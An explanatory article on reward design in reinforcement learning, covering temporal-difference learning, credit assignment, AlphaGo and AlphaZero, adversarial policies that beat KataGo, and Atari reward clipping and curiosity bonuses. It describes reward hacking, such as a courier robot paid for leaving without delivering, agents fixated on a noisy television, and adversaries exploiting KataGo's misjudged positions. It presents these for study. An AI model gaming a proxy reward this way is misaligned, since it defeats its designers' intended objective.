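# Specifying rewards for reinforcement learning: why it is easy in Go and hard in open-ended tasks

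## What are rewards and value functions?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is a number that the program receives after it acts. Researchers have used it to build programs that play Go and video games, to control robots and, more recently, to train the large language models behind chatbots and software agents. Unlike learning from examples, reinforcement learning doesn't require anyone to show the program the right move, but someone must supply the reward. This is far easier in Go, where the final position determines who won, than in tasks such as writing a good essay or cleaning a kitchen well enough, which have no comparable test of success.

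The learning program is called the *agent*, and everything it interacts with is its *environment*. At each step, the agent observes the *state*, which is the situation it is in (such as the position on the board or the joint angles of a robot arm), and picks an *action*. The environment then moves to a new state and sends back a number called the reward. The rule that produces this number is the *reward function*. For the agent, it is a fixed part of the task, like the rules of a game. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its *policy*, and learning means changing the policy.

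A good move may pay off only much later, so training aims at the *return*, the sum of rewards over time, usually with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The *discount factor* γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 counts in full if it comes on the next step, as 0.9 if it comes one step later, and as 0.81 a step after that. The choice of γ can change the task. If a robot's only reward is 1 for leaving a maze, it has no reason to hurry when γ is 1, because a slow escape yields the same return as a quick one. When γ is 0.9, a quicker escape yields a higher return.

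The *value function* V(s) is the average return G that an agent gets from state s onward if it follows a given policy. This is written V(s) = E[G | s], where E is the average over everything that might happen. The agent has to estimate this number, and researchers also call the learned estimate a value function. In his 2018 *Dorcas Cummings Lecture*, the neuroscientist Read Montague told a lay audience that such a function is the heart of the programs that play backgammon, Breakout and Go. He described it as, for practical purposes, a giant look-up table with a number for every board that the next move could produce.

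### Learning values one step at a time

One way to estimate V(s) is to wait until a run is over, add up the rewards that followed s, and nudge the estimate towards that total. This is Monte Carlo estimation. Temporal-difference learning, which Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed in the 1980s, does not wait for the end. After every step from a state s to a next state s′, with reward r, it makes the update

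V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

V(s) is the old guess about the return. The sum r + γV(s′) is a slightly better-informed guess because it includes one reward that has actually been received. The difference between them, in brackets, is the temporal-difference error, which is positive when a step went better than predicted and negative when it went worse. The step size α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the old guess moves toward the new one. The firing of some dopamine neurons resembles this error.

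Suppose a courier robot moves through three states, always in the same order: A at the depot, B on the street, and C at the customer's door. Leaving C ends the run and gives a reward of 1, and the other steps give 0. Let γ = 0.9 and α = 0.5. All three states start with a value of 0, and the end of the run has a value of 0.

On the first run, the steps from A to B and from B to C leave V(A) and V(B) at 0, because 0 + 0.5[0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0] = 0. When the robot then leaves C, it receives a reward of 1, and V(C) becomes 0 + 0.5[1 + 0 − 0] = 0.5. On the second run, V(B) rises to 0 + 0.5[0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0] = 0.225, because V(C) is now 0.5. V(A) stays at 0 until the third run, when it rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.225, or about 0.101.

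| After run | V(A) | V(B) | V(C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.225 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.101 | 0.45 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.253 | 0.619 | 0.938 |
| 10 | 0.766 | 0.890 | 0.999 |
| Exact value | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

The robot receives no reward at A. It estimates A's value from its estimate for B, which it bases on its estimate for C. Only the estimate for C is based directly on a reward the robot has received. An agent that can choose between actions uses such estimates to improve its policy. It shifts towards actions that lead to states of higher value, re-estimates the values for the changed policy, and repeats.

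### A wrong reward and a wrong value

A learned value function is only a forecast of reward. It can sound like a statement of the goal, because in ordinary speech what people value is what they care about. But whether the function predicts the reward accurately is a separate question from whether the reward measures what the designers want. Estimating values is part of optimising a reward, and *The Reward Problem* (Mathewson, 2024) similarly separates the question of how to optimise a reward signal efficiently once it exists from the question of where the signal comes from.

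After two runs the courier's V(A) is 0, while the exact value is 0.81. More runs will correct this error. The reward rule has a separate fault, which is that it rewards the robot for leaving the customer's door whether or not it has delivered the parcel. If the robot drives off every time with the parcel still on board, the values still converge to 0.81, 0.9 and 1. They are exactly right as forecasts, since the robot does go on to collect that reward. If the designers had rewarded only handing over the parcel, the exact values for the same behaviour would be 0, 0 and 0. More runs can't reveal this fault, because the update depends only on the temporal-difference error, which is zero at every step once the values have converged.

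The faulty reward affects the robot's behaviour when it has a choice at C. It can leave at once, for a return of 1, or spend a step handing over the parcel and then leave, for a return of 0.9. An accurate value function ranks leaving at once above delivering, so the better the agent learns, the less often it delivers the parcel. An agent that chose at random would deliver half the parcels. Under the corrected reward, the return would be 0 for leaving at once and 0.9 for delivering first.

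Delivering the parcel is the *intended objective*, which is what the designers want done, whether or not anyone has written it down. The reward for leaving the door is a *proxy reward*, a measurable stand-in for that objective. *Reward misspecification* is a mismatch between the reward function and the intended objective. *Reward hacking*, or specification gaming, means earning high reward in a way that defeats the intended objective. Theorists have since defined it formally.

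The same thing happens in families. A father who wants his daughter to exercise more offers her money for every 10,000 steps on a pedometer. Exercise is the intended objective and the step count is the proxy. They are slightly mismatched from the first day, since an hour of swimming earns nothing and walking to the fridge counts. Reward hacking begins only when she clips the pedometer to the dog, although the rule has not changed. If she hadn't thought of this, she might have kept walking for years, and her father would have had no reason to think the rule was bad.

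### Why one score at the end teaches slowly

A correct reward can still be hard to learn from. A game of chess involves dozens of decisions on each side, and a language model working on a piece of software may take hundreds of steps before it gets feedback on whether the result works. Working out which of those decisions deserve credit or blame is called the *credit assignment problem*. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret et al., 2023) describes it as learning, from a finite amount of experience, how much an action influences an outcome.

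Montague uses a bug in a cage on a table to illustrate the problem of working out which action caused an outcome. Someone opens the cage door, and the bug wanders out, crosses the table, falls off the edge and bumps its head. The bug's mistake was going through the door, because every path beyond it ended badly, even though the last step looks like the one to blame. Many learning methods get such cases wrong at first because, as Pignatelli and colleagues note, they use closeness in time as a stand-in for cause and reinforce whatever came shortly before the outcome.

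The survey also distinguishes delayed rewards, where actions regularly affect the outcome but the effect shows up late, from sparse rewards, where most actions make no difference and only a few rare sequences succeed. The literature often conflates the two. In a standard test that combines a bit of both, the agent has to pick up a key that later opens a door to the reward. The agent first succeeds through exploration, which at that stage is mostly luck. Credit assignment can begin only when the agent has a success to learn from, and several widely used algorithms struggle to extract a reliable signal from a handful of successes. Pignatelli and colleagues consider it an open question how many successes a method needs before it starts to improve.

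These problems get worse as the chain of states gets longer. In the courier example the reward moved back by one state per run, so in a chain of 1,000 states the first state's value would not change until the thousandth run, and then only minutely. Even so, the courier's task is relatively easy because nothing in it is random. A large step size does no harm, and the number of runs needed grows only in proportion to the length of the chain. Noisy tasks need smaller step sizes and therefore more runs. Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018), in *RUDDER*, prove that with delayed rewards the number of updates that temporal-difference learning needs to correct its initial bias grows exponentially with the number of steps of delay.

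Monte Carlo estimation doesn't need to pass value back one state at a time, so it would raise the courier's V(A) to 0.405 on the first run. But its estimates are noisy, because the final total reflects every decision and accident in the run, and the estimate has to average over all the ways the run might have continued. Arjona-Medina and colleagues propose a way around both the slow passing back of value and the noise. They train a network to predict the final return from the whole sequence of states and actions, then set the reward at each step to the change in that prediction. The total for each run stays the same, so the best policies do too, but the reward arrives close to the action that earned it. In their experiments this improved scores on Atari games, most clearly on those with delayed rewards.

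Designers can also add intermediate rewards by hand, a practice known as *reward shaping*, which can greatly speed up learning. Mathewson recounts that when OpenAI trained a system for the team video game Dota 2, the main version earned shaped rewards for a weighted mix of events in the game. A version rewarded only for winning and penalized for losing learned about ten times more slowly and stalled for a while midway through training. But every added reward is another proxy, and designers may misspecify it. The Dota 2 designers wanted the system to win, and they rewarded the other events because they believed those events led to winning.

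Language models have made credit assignment a pressing problem again. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) describes it as the bottleneck both in training models to reason and in training them to act over many steps, and notes that it gets harder as the sequences get longer. The textbook remedy is a learned value function, but *GraphHCA* (2026) points out that training one at the scale of a language model is expensive, and particularly difficult when the only reward is a single number at the end.

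A common method called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) doesn't use a learned value function. Instead, the model attempts the same task several times, and each final score is compared with the group's average. In the basic form of GRPO, every step of an above-average attempt receives the same credit, including any mistakes. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) argues that this average reflects the expected score at the start of the task and ignores how that expectation changes along the way. Scoring each step separately doesn't easily fix this, because comparisons between single steps are noisy. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore mixes whole-attempt and single-step credit in proportions that vary from one decision to the next.

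*Self-Credit* (2026) has the model summarise its work as it goes and cite the turns that were critical. The training method then checks those citations by comparing successful attempts with failed ones, and gives extra weight to the cited turns. This outperformed the strongest competing methods on difficult search and research tasks, which suggests that agents can learn more from a single score than they usually do. However, all of these methods take the score as given, so if it is a poor proxy, better credit assignment only makes the agent learn the wrong behaviour sooner.

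### What makes a task open-ended

An *open-ended task*, such as writing a letter of condolence or designing a park, has many acceptable outcomes and no agreed measure of success. Chess is long and difficult but not open-ended, because both players accept the result. The main obstacle is probably the lack of an agreed measure rather than the number of acceptable outcomes, since, as Pignatelli and colleagues observe, good behaviour is easier to find when many routes lead to it. Two sensible readers may rank the same two letters in opposite orders without either making a mistake that a program could detect. Anyone who trains an agent to write such letters therefore has to choose a proxy for quality, and that choice decides much of what counts as a good letter in training.

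Mathewson argues that researchers have managed with hand-written reward functions because they also built the environments, whereas "we do not program the world". Many practical tasks fall between these two cases. For example, a program can check whether software passes its tests, but whether its future maintainers will be able to follow the code is a matter of opinion, and the designers may care about that just as much.

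## Why is the reward in Go reliable?

In Go, two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the intersections of a 19-by-19 grid. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty intersection next to it. Players may pass instead of placing a stone, and two passes in a row end the game. Each side then gets one point for every intersection it occupies or surrounds, and White gets a few extra points, called *komi*, to compensate for moving second.

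Suppose Black ends with 185 of the 361 intersections and White with 176. White also receives 7.5 points of komi, for a total of 183.5, so Black wins by 1.5 points. If one of Black's intersections had gone to White, White would have won by 184.5 to 184. The half point rules out ties. A program that learns from the game gets +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, whatever the margin.

This number captures the whole objective, because winning at Go just means having the higher score. A Go program can't earn +1 without winning, whereas the courier robot could earn its reward without delivering the parcel. The reward is only right for designers who want wins, though. It would be a poor proxy for giving beginners an enjoyable game, since the program would earn the most by beating them every time.

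Human players also leave one part of the scoring to judgement. When they stop, they agree on which stones are "dead", meaning that they could not escape capture, and remove them before counting. A program in training often stops at boards where this convention gives no clear answer, so it needs a scoring rule that a computer can apply to any board. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues therefore used Tromp-Taylor scoring to train AlphaGo Zero, Google DeepMind's 2017 Go program. Under these rules every stone still on the board counts as alive, so a player has to capture dead stones before passing to have them removed. They used Chinese rules for tournament games.

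### AlphaGo

A finished game of Go is easy to score, but choosing a move is hard because a position offers about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, too many for any computer to check every continuation. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how DeepMind's first AlphaGo chose moves despite this. Its reward was 0 after every move except the last, when it was +1 for a win or −1 for a loss.

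DeepMind first trained a *policy network*, which assigns a probability to each legal move, to predict human moves in 30 million positions from games between strong amateurs. It predicted the human's move correctly 57% of the time. DeepMind then trained a copy of the network directly on winning, for which matching human moves had been a proxy. The copy played against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself, and training made its moves more likely after a win and less likely after a loss. After about 1.28 million games, which took one day on 50 graphics processors, it beat the original network more than 80% of the time.

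A separate *value network* learned to predict the winner from a given position. When trained on complete human games, it memorised results, because successive positions in a game differ by one stone but share a single result. Its average squared error was 0.19 on the games it had seen and 0.37 on new ones. The team then trained it on 30 million positions, each from a different self-play game, which brought the errors to 0.226 and 0.234. The result of a game is exact but carries very little information, so the network needed a great many games.

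During play, AlphaGo combined the networks with *Monte Carlo tree search*, which explores possible continuations, mostly the promising ones. It won 494 of 495 games against other programs. In October 2015 it beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in a formal match, though Fan won two of five faster informal games. A later version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1 in March 2016.

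### AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero

AlphaGo Zero trained without human games. Its single network had adjustable weights θ (theta) that started at random values. Given a position, the network produced a probability p for every move and a forecast v of the result for the player to move, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win.

In *self-play* the program plays both sides. Before each move it runs 1,600 simulations, each of which starts at the current board and follows a path through possible continuations. At every position s along the path, it picks the move a with the highest sum Q(s, a) + U(s, a). Q is the average forecast from the simulations that have already gone through that move. U is a bonus for moves that deserve a closer look:

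U(s, a) = k · P(s, a) · √(total visits to s) / (1 + visits to a)

P is the network's probability for the move, and k is a constant. The bonus is large for moves that have a high P and that the search has rarely tried, and it shrinks with every visit. When the path reaches a new position, the network forecasts the result, and the search averages that forecast into Q for every move on the path. If the path reaches the end of a game, the search instead uses the actual result, which the rules determine.

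The search then converts its visit counts into a set of move probabilities, written π (here a list of probabilities, not the number 3.14). The program picks a move from these and carries on until the game ends. The scoring rule gives the result z, which is +1 or −1 from the viewpoint of the player to move. Training adjusts the network to reduce the loss

l = (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term compares the forecast with the result. If v was 0.2, meaning a 60% chance of winning, the term is 0.64 after a win and 1.44 after a loss. Averaged over many games, the term is smallest when v equals the average result from that position, which is the value function with γ = 1. Because this is Monte Carlo estimation, the targets are noisy and the network needs many games.

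The second term pulls the network's move probabilities toward those of the search. Suppose the search gives three moves probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, while the network gives 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The term is then about 0.89, and it would fall to its minimum of about 0.80 if the network matched the search. Matching the search improves the network because looking ahead makes the search much stronger than the network alone. On the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of games, the fully trained AlphaGo Zero was rated 5,185 with search and 3,055 when its network played without it.

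The third term is a small penalty on large weights, with c = 0.0001, which discourages memorising. Only z in the formula comes from outside the program. The rules of Go determine it, and the network and the search compute the rest.

After three days of training on 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won 100–0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. A larger network, trained for 40 days on 29 million games, won 89–11 against AlphaGo Master, which had used human games in training and had beaten top professionals 60–0 online. Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to imitate human players. It predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day of training, so a reward for playing like an expert would have produced a weaker player.

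AlphaZero applied nearly the same method to Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess). According to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), it started from random play, given only the rules, reached a superhuman level in all three games within 24 hours, and beat a champion program in each. *Reinforcement Learning and Life Cycle Assessment for a Circular Economy* (2025) puts AlphaZero's chess training at about 44 million games in nine hours. The training method carried over from game to game, but *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained for chess can't play Go well. Each new game required a new network and a new set of rules, which included the reward.

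### What makes the method work

Go's scoring rule determines the winner from any final board, however strange, just as a proof checker accepts or rejects any proof. Whoever specifies the reward therefore doesn't have to foresee unusual strategies.

The player can change the score only by playing. The daughter in the pedometer example could clip the device to the dog because her options weren't limited to walking. On each turn, a Go program can only pass or place a stone on one of the 361 intersections, so it has at most 362 options, and none of them can change the code that counts the points. The short, fixed list of actions also helps the search, which can work out exactly what follows from each move.

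Those two properties make the reward correct, but they would not be enough for learning if games were slow or difficult to produce. AlphaGo Zero needed about 0.4 seconds per move. A person who played three games a day would take more than 26,000 years to play the 29 million games of its longer run. Games are easy to produce because a computer can follow the rules of Go perfectly, so a simulated game is the same as a real one. A simulated kitchen may differ from a real one in ways that matter.

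Self-play also supplies an opponent of the right strength. A beginner who only faced a champion would lose every game, and couldn't learn from a constant result of −1 which moves were better. When both sides are equally strong, small improvements affect who wins. To keep the standard of play rising, DeepMind let a new version of AlphaGo Zero generate training games only after it had won more than 55% of 400 games against the best version so far.

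### Beating a superhuman program

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested whether a program trained with such a reward over many games could still have serious weaknesses. They chose KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which learns by self-play much as AlphaZero did. They trained a second program, the *adversary*, only to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could place stones or pass like any other player, and it learned from wins and losses, as KataGo had.

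The adversary's training differed from ordinary self-play in two ways. The adversary learned only from its own moves, so that it would exploit KataGo instead of copying it. When its search looked ahead, it took KataGo's replies from KataGo's network, which the researchers could query but not inspect. A randomly initialised adversary would lose almost every game against a strong opponent, so the researchers started it against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it improved.

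The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, and was trained with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It secured a small corner and left scattered stones in the area that KataGo controlled. KataGo passed, then the adversary passed, which ended the game. Human players would have removed the scattered stones as dead and awarded KataGo the win. Under Tromp-Taylor rules the stones counted as alive, so KataGo got no points for the empty space they bordered.

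KataGo misjudged a game whose rules it had been trained on, and the researchers had switched off the optional settings that make it pass as a human would. Someone who regards the human rules as the real game could still see this as a dispute about scoring and call it reward misspecification. When the researchers barred KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, the first adversary lost all 1,000 of its games against this version. In 2025, KataGo's developers added a setting that makes the search examine both passing and playing on whenever a pass would end the game, according to the release notes that accompany KataGo's *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS* (2026).

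Wang and colleagues trained a new adversary against the version of KataGo that could no longer pass too early. This adversary lets KataGo build a large ring-shaped group of stones, then surrounds and captures it. The capture is so large that KataGo would lose under any version of the scoring rules. The adversary won all 1,048 games against the modified KataGo when KataGo played without search. It also won 97.3% of games against the ordinary KataGo running 4,096 simulations, or *visits*, per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than any human. When KataGo used ten million visits per move, which can take over an hour on good home hardware, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games. Training the adversary took about 14% as much computing power as training KataGo.

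KataGo beats professionals but loses to an adversarial program that amateurs beat. For most of each lost game, KataGo's estimated chance of winning was above 99%, and the estimate often collapsed only one move before the capture.

People can use the same trick. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program online, without computer help. He won even after giving it nine free stones at the start, though a professional with that advantage would almost never lose. For comparison, in July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, took two free stones in an ordinary match against KataGo and won 2–1. The Korean journalist 강 (2026) reports in *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승* that Shin lost the first game badly and won the third by 11.5 points.

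Ke Jie, a former world champion who lost to AlphaGo in 2017, has said that he would certainly have won if he had known of the weakness then (凤凰网, *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式*, 2026). Nobody can check this against the program he faced, but it is plausible. Wang and colleagues cite a separate experiment in which an adversary won 65% of games against a replica of AlphaZero running 800 visits per move.

### Attempts to repair KataGo

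In December 2022 KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions with the ring attack already under way. This worked against the existing adversary, which won none of 50 games against a May 2023 network using just 32 visits per move. But when Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, it began to win again with a slightly different ring.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) then tested three defences. The first was KataGo's own, which by then had run for longer and included more positions. The second was nine rounds of alternately training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. The third was a Go program built on a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. KataGo used a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, and KataGo's developer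 had suggested that this might explain why it misjudges large rings.

Each row below pairs a defender with an attacker trained to beat it. The first three rows come from Wang and colleagues, and the rest come from Tseng and colleagues.

| Defender | Attack | Defender's visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo 2022, no defence | Ring | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| KataGo 2022, no defence | Ring | 10,000,000 | 72% |
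| KataGo May 2023, trained on ring positions | Ring | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo December 2023, more such training | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo December 2023, more such training | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo May 2024, more such training | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, new attacker | 512 | 81% |
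| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences gave KataGo some protection at high visit counts. The new attacker that won 81% of games at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096. *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research group FAR.AI, reports that the ring attack's win rate against the December 2023 network fell from 65% to 27% when KataGo used 65,536 visits. But about 64 visits are enough for superhuman play, so most of these defeats happened at settings where KataGo should have been far too strong for the attackers. The attackers also needed much less computing power than the programs they beat. The one that won 81% of its games used less than 5% of the defender's total.

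The "gift" in the table is a different weakness. KataGo gives away two stones for no benefit, in a position where it would need to take one back at once but can't, because a rule forbids repeating an earlier board position. KataGo had trained with this rule, and one of its network's inputs marks the forbidden moves.

Changing the network did not remove the ring weakness, so convolution is not the cause, or at least not the only one. In May 2026 KataGo added experimental support for training transformers. Transformers may well make KataGo stronger, but on this evidence they are unlikely to remove the weakness by themselves.

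### A wrong value, not a wrong reward

In every game that KataGo lost to a ring, it correctly received a reward of −1. The adversaries learned to beat it from that same signal. The error was in KataGo's forecast, v, which stayed close to +1 in positions that were already lost or about to be. Changing the reward would not have helped, because the reward already penalised the mistake in full.

More runs corrected the courier robot's wrong values because the robot passed through every state on every run. A Go program meets only a tiny fraction of possible positions, and which ones it meets depends on how it and its opponent play. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play lets some errors persist. If a program's only opponent has the same strength and habits, both sides may misjudge a certain shape and the error may never be corrected, because neither side tries to exploit it.

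More practice also left the defender vulnerable. In the nine-round experiment, 18% of its training games in each round were against the latest attacker, and it learned to beat that attacker more than 95% of the time. It then lost again to small changes in the ring, although people find the variants about equally easy to defend against. Tseng and colleagues think a large enough collection of attacks might still produce a full defence, but finding attacks took 18 times as much computing power as training against them. Both groups also suggest training against a varied population of opponents instead of a single copy, though neither tested this on Go.

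## Is a high Atari score the same as playing well?

The Atari 2600, a games console released in 1977, ran games such as Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders. Most of them show a running score, and a program can use every change in that score as its reward, so researchers don't have to write a reward function for each game. Irpan (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet*, gives this as a reason Atari is such a good benchmark, because "the goal in every game is to maximize score" and everyone works with the same rewards. Simulating the console also takes little compute, so experience is easy to produce.

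In Go, the result of the game directly defines success. Game designers created Atari scores to entertain people, and when the score is used as a reward, a learning agent can receive points too rarely or for actions that don't help it play well.

### Learning from pixels

In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues trained a program called DQN (deep Q-network) on seven Atari games. It received the screen image, the change in score, a signal when the game ended and the list of possible joystick actions, but not the rules. The team shrank each image to 84 by 84 grey pixels and fed the network four frames at a time, because a single frame doesn't show which way a ball is moving.

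For each action a in the current situation s, the network outputs Q(s, a), an estimate of the return if the agent takes that action and plays as well as possible afterwards. After each step, which brings a reward r and a new situation s′, DQN computes a target:

y = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

The maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. Training reduces the squared difference between y and Q(s, a). Suppose γ is 0.99, the ball has just broken a brick for a reward of 1, and the best estimate in the new situation is 5. The target is then 1 + 0.99 × 5 = 5.95. If the network had estimated 5.5, training raises that estimate slightly. This is temporal-difference learning, as with the courier robot, except that the update assumes the agent will take the best next action.

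DQN began by pressing buttons at random. Over the first million frames, it shifted to following its own estimates of the best action 90% of the time. It stored its most recent million frames and trained on small random samples of them, because consecutive frames are too similar for it to learn much from them in order.

The table gives average scores from 2013. Each human score is an expert player's median after about two hours of practice at that game. The last column is scaled so that random play is 0% and the human score is 100%.

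| Game | Random play | DQN | Human expert | DQN on the human scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.2 | 168 | 31 | 560% |
| Pong | −20.4 | 20 | −3 | 232% |
| Enduro | 0 | 470 | 368 | 128% |
| Beam Rider | 354 | 4,092 | 7,456 | 53% |
| Space Invaders | 179 | 581 | 3,690 | 11% |
| Q*bert | 157 | 1,952 | 18,900 | 10% |
| Seaquest | 110 | 1,705 | 28,010 | 6% |

Mnih and colleagues attribute the three weakest results to games that need a strategy extending over a long time.

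In 2015 DeepMind published results for an improved DQN on 49 games, using the same network design and settings for each. *From Pixels to Actions* (Kumaran and Hassabis, 2015) reports that it beat earlier machine-learning methods on 43 of them. In Breakout it learned to dig a tunnel through one end of the wall so that the ball bounced around behind the wall and broke bricks from the back. According to *Nature DQN*, a commentary on the 2015 paper, DQN passed 75% of a professional tester's level on 29 games and reached 1,708% in Boxing, but it reached only 2.5% in Private Eye and scored zero in Montezuma's Revenge. *Learning to Play* overstates the results by crediting DQN with play equal to humans on all 49 games. Irpan notes that DQN's median score across the larger standard set of 57 games never reached the human level, even after 200 million frames.

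### What clipping discards

During training, Mnih and colleagues replaced every gain in points with +1 and every loss with −1, whatever its size, so DQN did not learn from the actual scores. Points vary enormously between games, and a learning rate that suits small rewards can produce far too large an update when rewards are large. This *reward clipping* let the same settings work for every game.

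Clipping also changed the task. In Ms. Pac-Man, a ghost can be worth 1,600 points and a pellet far less, but after clipping each counts as 1, so two pellets are better than one ghost. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) points out that the agent can't tell a reward of 1 from a reward of 1,000, even when they come from very different situations. An agent with clipped rewards learns to score often, regardless of how many points it gets each time. DeepMind therefore trained DQN on a proxy for the score but evaluated it on the score itself.

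van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016), in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, tested what happens without the proxy. Their method, Pop-Art, tracks the typical size and spread of the training targets and rescales them to a standard range. Whenever the scale changes, it also adjusts the network's last layer so that existing predictions stay the same. With Pop-Art and unclipped rewards, a later version of DQN learned to hunt ghosts in Ms. Pac-Man and scored more.

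In other games, learning from the true score produced worse results. In Time Pilot, the agent with unclipped rewards rushed to shoot the mothership, which brought many points and ended the level. The agent with clipped rewards ignored the mothership, shot at anything that moved, and scored more points overall. Van Hasselt and colleagues explain that both agents were short-sighted. With γ at 0.99 and about 15 decisions per second, a reward 12 seconds away counts for only about 16% of an immediate one. The agent with unclipped rewards therefore took the large immediate reward, while clipping happened to favour a safer strategy. Pop-Art did at least as well as clipping on 32 of 57 games, and the median difference was only 0.4%. Clipping was a lucky proxy because scoring often and scoring highly usually go together in Atari games.

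### Montezuma's Revenge

In Montezuma's Revenge, the player guides an explorer through underground rooms full of traps, collecting keys to open doors. The game gives points for things a good player would collect anyway, such as keys and treasure, so the score is a reasonable measure of progress. But the rewards are hundreds of steps apart even for an expert, and many mistakes along the way are fatal. An agent acting at random finds the first key once every few hundred thousand steps and leaves the first room once every few million. Until it finds that key, every reward is 0, so a network that predicts 0 everywhere has no error to learn from.

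One remedy is to reward the agent for exploring. Its reward becomes e + i, where e comes from the game and i is an *exploration bonus* for reaching something new. The simplest bonus depends on n, the number of times the agent has visited a state. For example, i = 1/√n gives 1 on the first visit and 0.1 on the hundredth. But on a video screen, almost no picture recurs exactly, so nearly every state would count as new.

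Another approach uses prediction error as a measure of novelty. The agent trains a second network to predict what it will see next, and its bonus is the size of the mistake. The bonus shrinks as a place becomes familiar, which pushes the agent towards unfamiliar ones. Researchers call this *curiosity*. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, trained agents on curiosity alone, with no access to the score. One version still scored more points than random play in about three quarters of 48 Atari games. In Breakout, breaking bricks creates patterns the agent hasn't seen, whereas losing the last life brings back the familiar full wall, so a curious agent tries to keep the game going. The researchers suggest that curiosity works because designers arrange games so that players who look for something new also make progress. In some games, however,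 the curious agent did worse than random play.

### The noisy television

An agent that seeks out prediction errors can get stuck on anything random. If it finds a television showing static, it can never predict the next picture, so it keeps getting rewarded for watching. Researchers had long discussed this as a thought experiment before Burda and colleagues tested it in a nine-room maze with a reward of 1 in the farthest room. An agent without curiosity never found the reward, while a curious one usually learned to reach it every time. When the researchers added a television and an action that changed the channel at random, learning slowed drastically, though some agents still reached the goal reliably after much longer training.

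The bonus is itself a proxy, because designers want the agent to learn useful things about its surroundings and measure this by surprise. Changing channels on the television keeps surprising the agent without teaching it anything, so an agent that does this is hacking a reward that was supposed to help with a different problem.

*Random network distillation* reduces the trouble by changing what the agent has to predict. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, start with a network f whose weights are random and never change. It turns each screen x into a list of numbers that mean nothing in particular. A second network, g, learns to reproduce those numbers from the screens the agent has visited. The bonus is the squared error

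i = ‖g(x) − f(x)‖²

The bonus is small on screens like those g has trained on, where g predicts f's output accurately, and large on unfamiliar screens. f always gives the same output for the same screen, so the output g has to predict contains no randomness, and the agent doesn't have to predict what comes next.

Burda and colleagues compared this bonus with ordinary next-step curiosity and with no bonus. The first row of the table shows results for the same learning algorithm trained only on the game's rewards.

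| Method | Montezuma's Revenge | Venture | Private Eye | Pitfall! |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 2,497 | 0 | 105 | 0 |
| Next-step curiosity | 400 | 1,712 | 33 | 0 |
| Random network distillation | 8,152 | 1,859 | 8,666 | −3 |
| Average human | 4,753 | 1,188 | 69,571 | 6,464 |

Next-step curiosity did poorly in Montezuma's Revenge because the setup unintentionally created a noisy-television problem. To stop agents from memorising a fixed sequence of moves, the researchers had made the simulated joystick sometimes repeat the previous action. An agent at the boundary between two rooms therefore couldn't predict which room it would be in next, so it kept earning curiosity reward by going back and forth between them.

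The best run with random network distillation visited all 24 rooms of the first level and scored 17,500, but the method usually failed to finish that level. The level has four keys and six doors, any key opens any door, and each key works only once. The last two doors are one behind the other, so the agent has to save two keys for them by passing two easier doors and giving up the immediate points for opening those. The bonus for saving keys was too small to outweigh those points. Agents that had collected all the rewards they could reliably get also began jumping back and forth over a moving skull, possibly because such dangerous moments were rare in their experience and so still earned a bonus.

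The method is also vulnerable to static, since every new pattern of noise is still an unfamiliar picture. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) found that an agent using it spent roughly two to four times as long in the room with the television as an agent trained to reach a specified goal. The television had a modest effect on success rates, lowering the first agent's by about 11% and the second's by about 8%.

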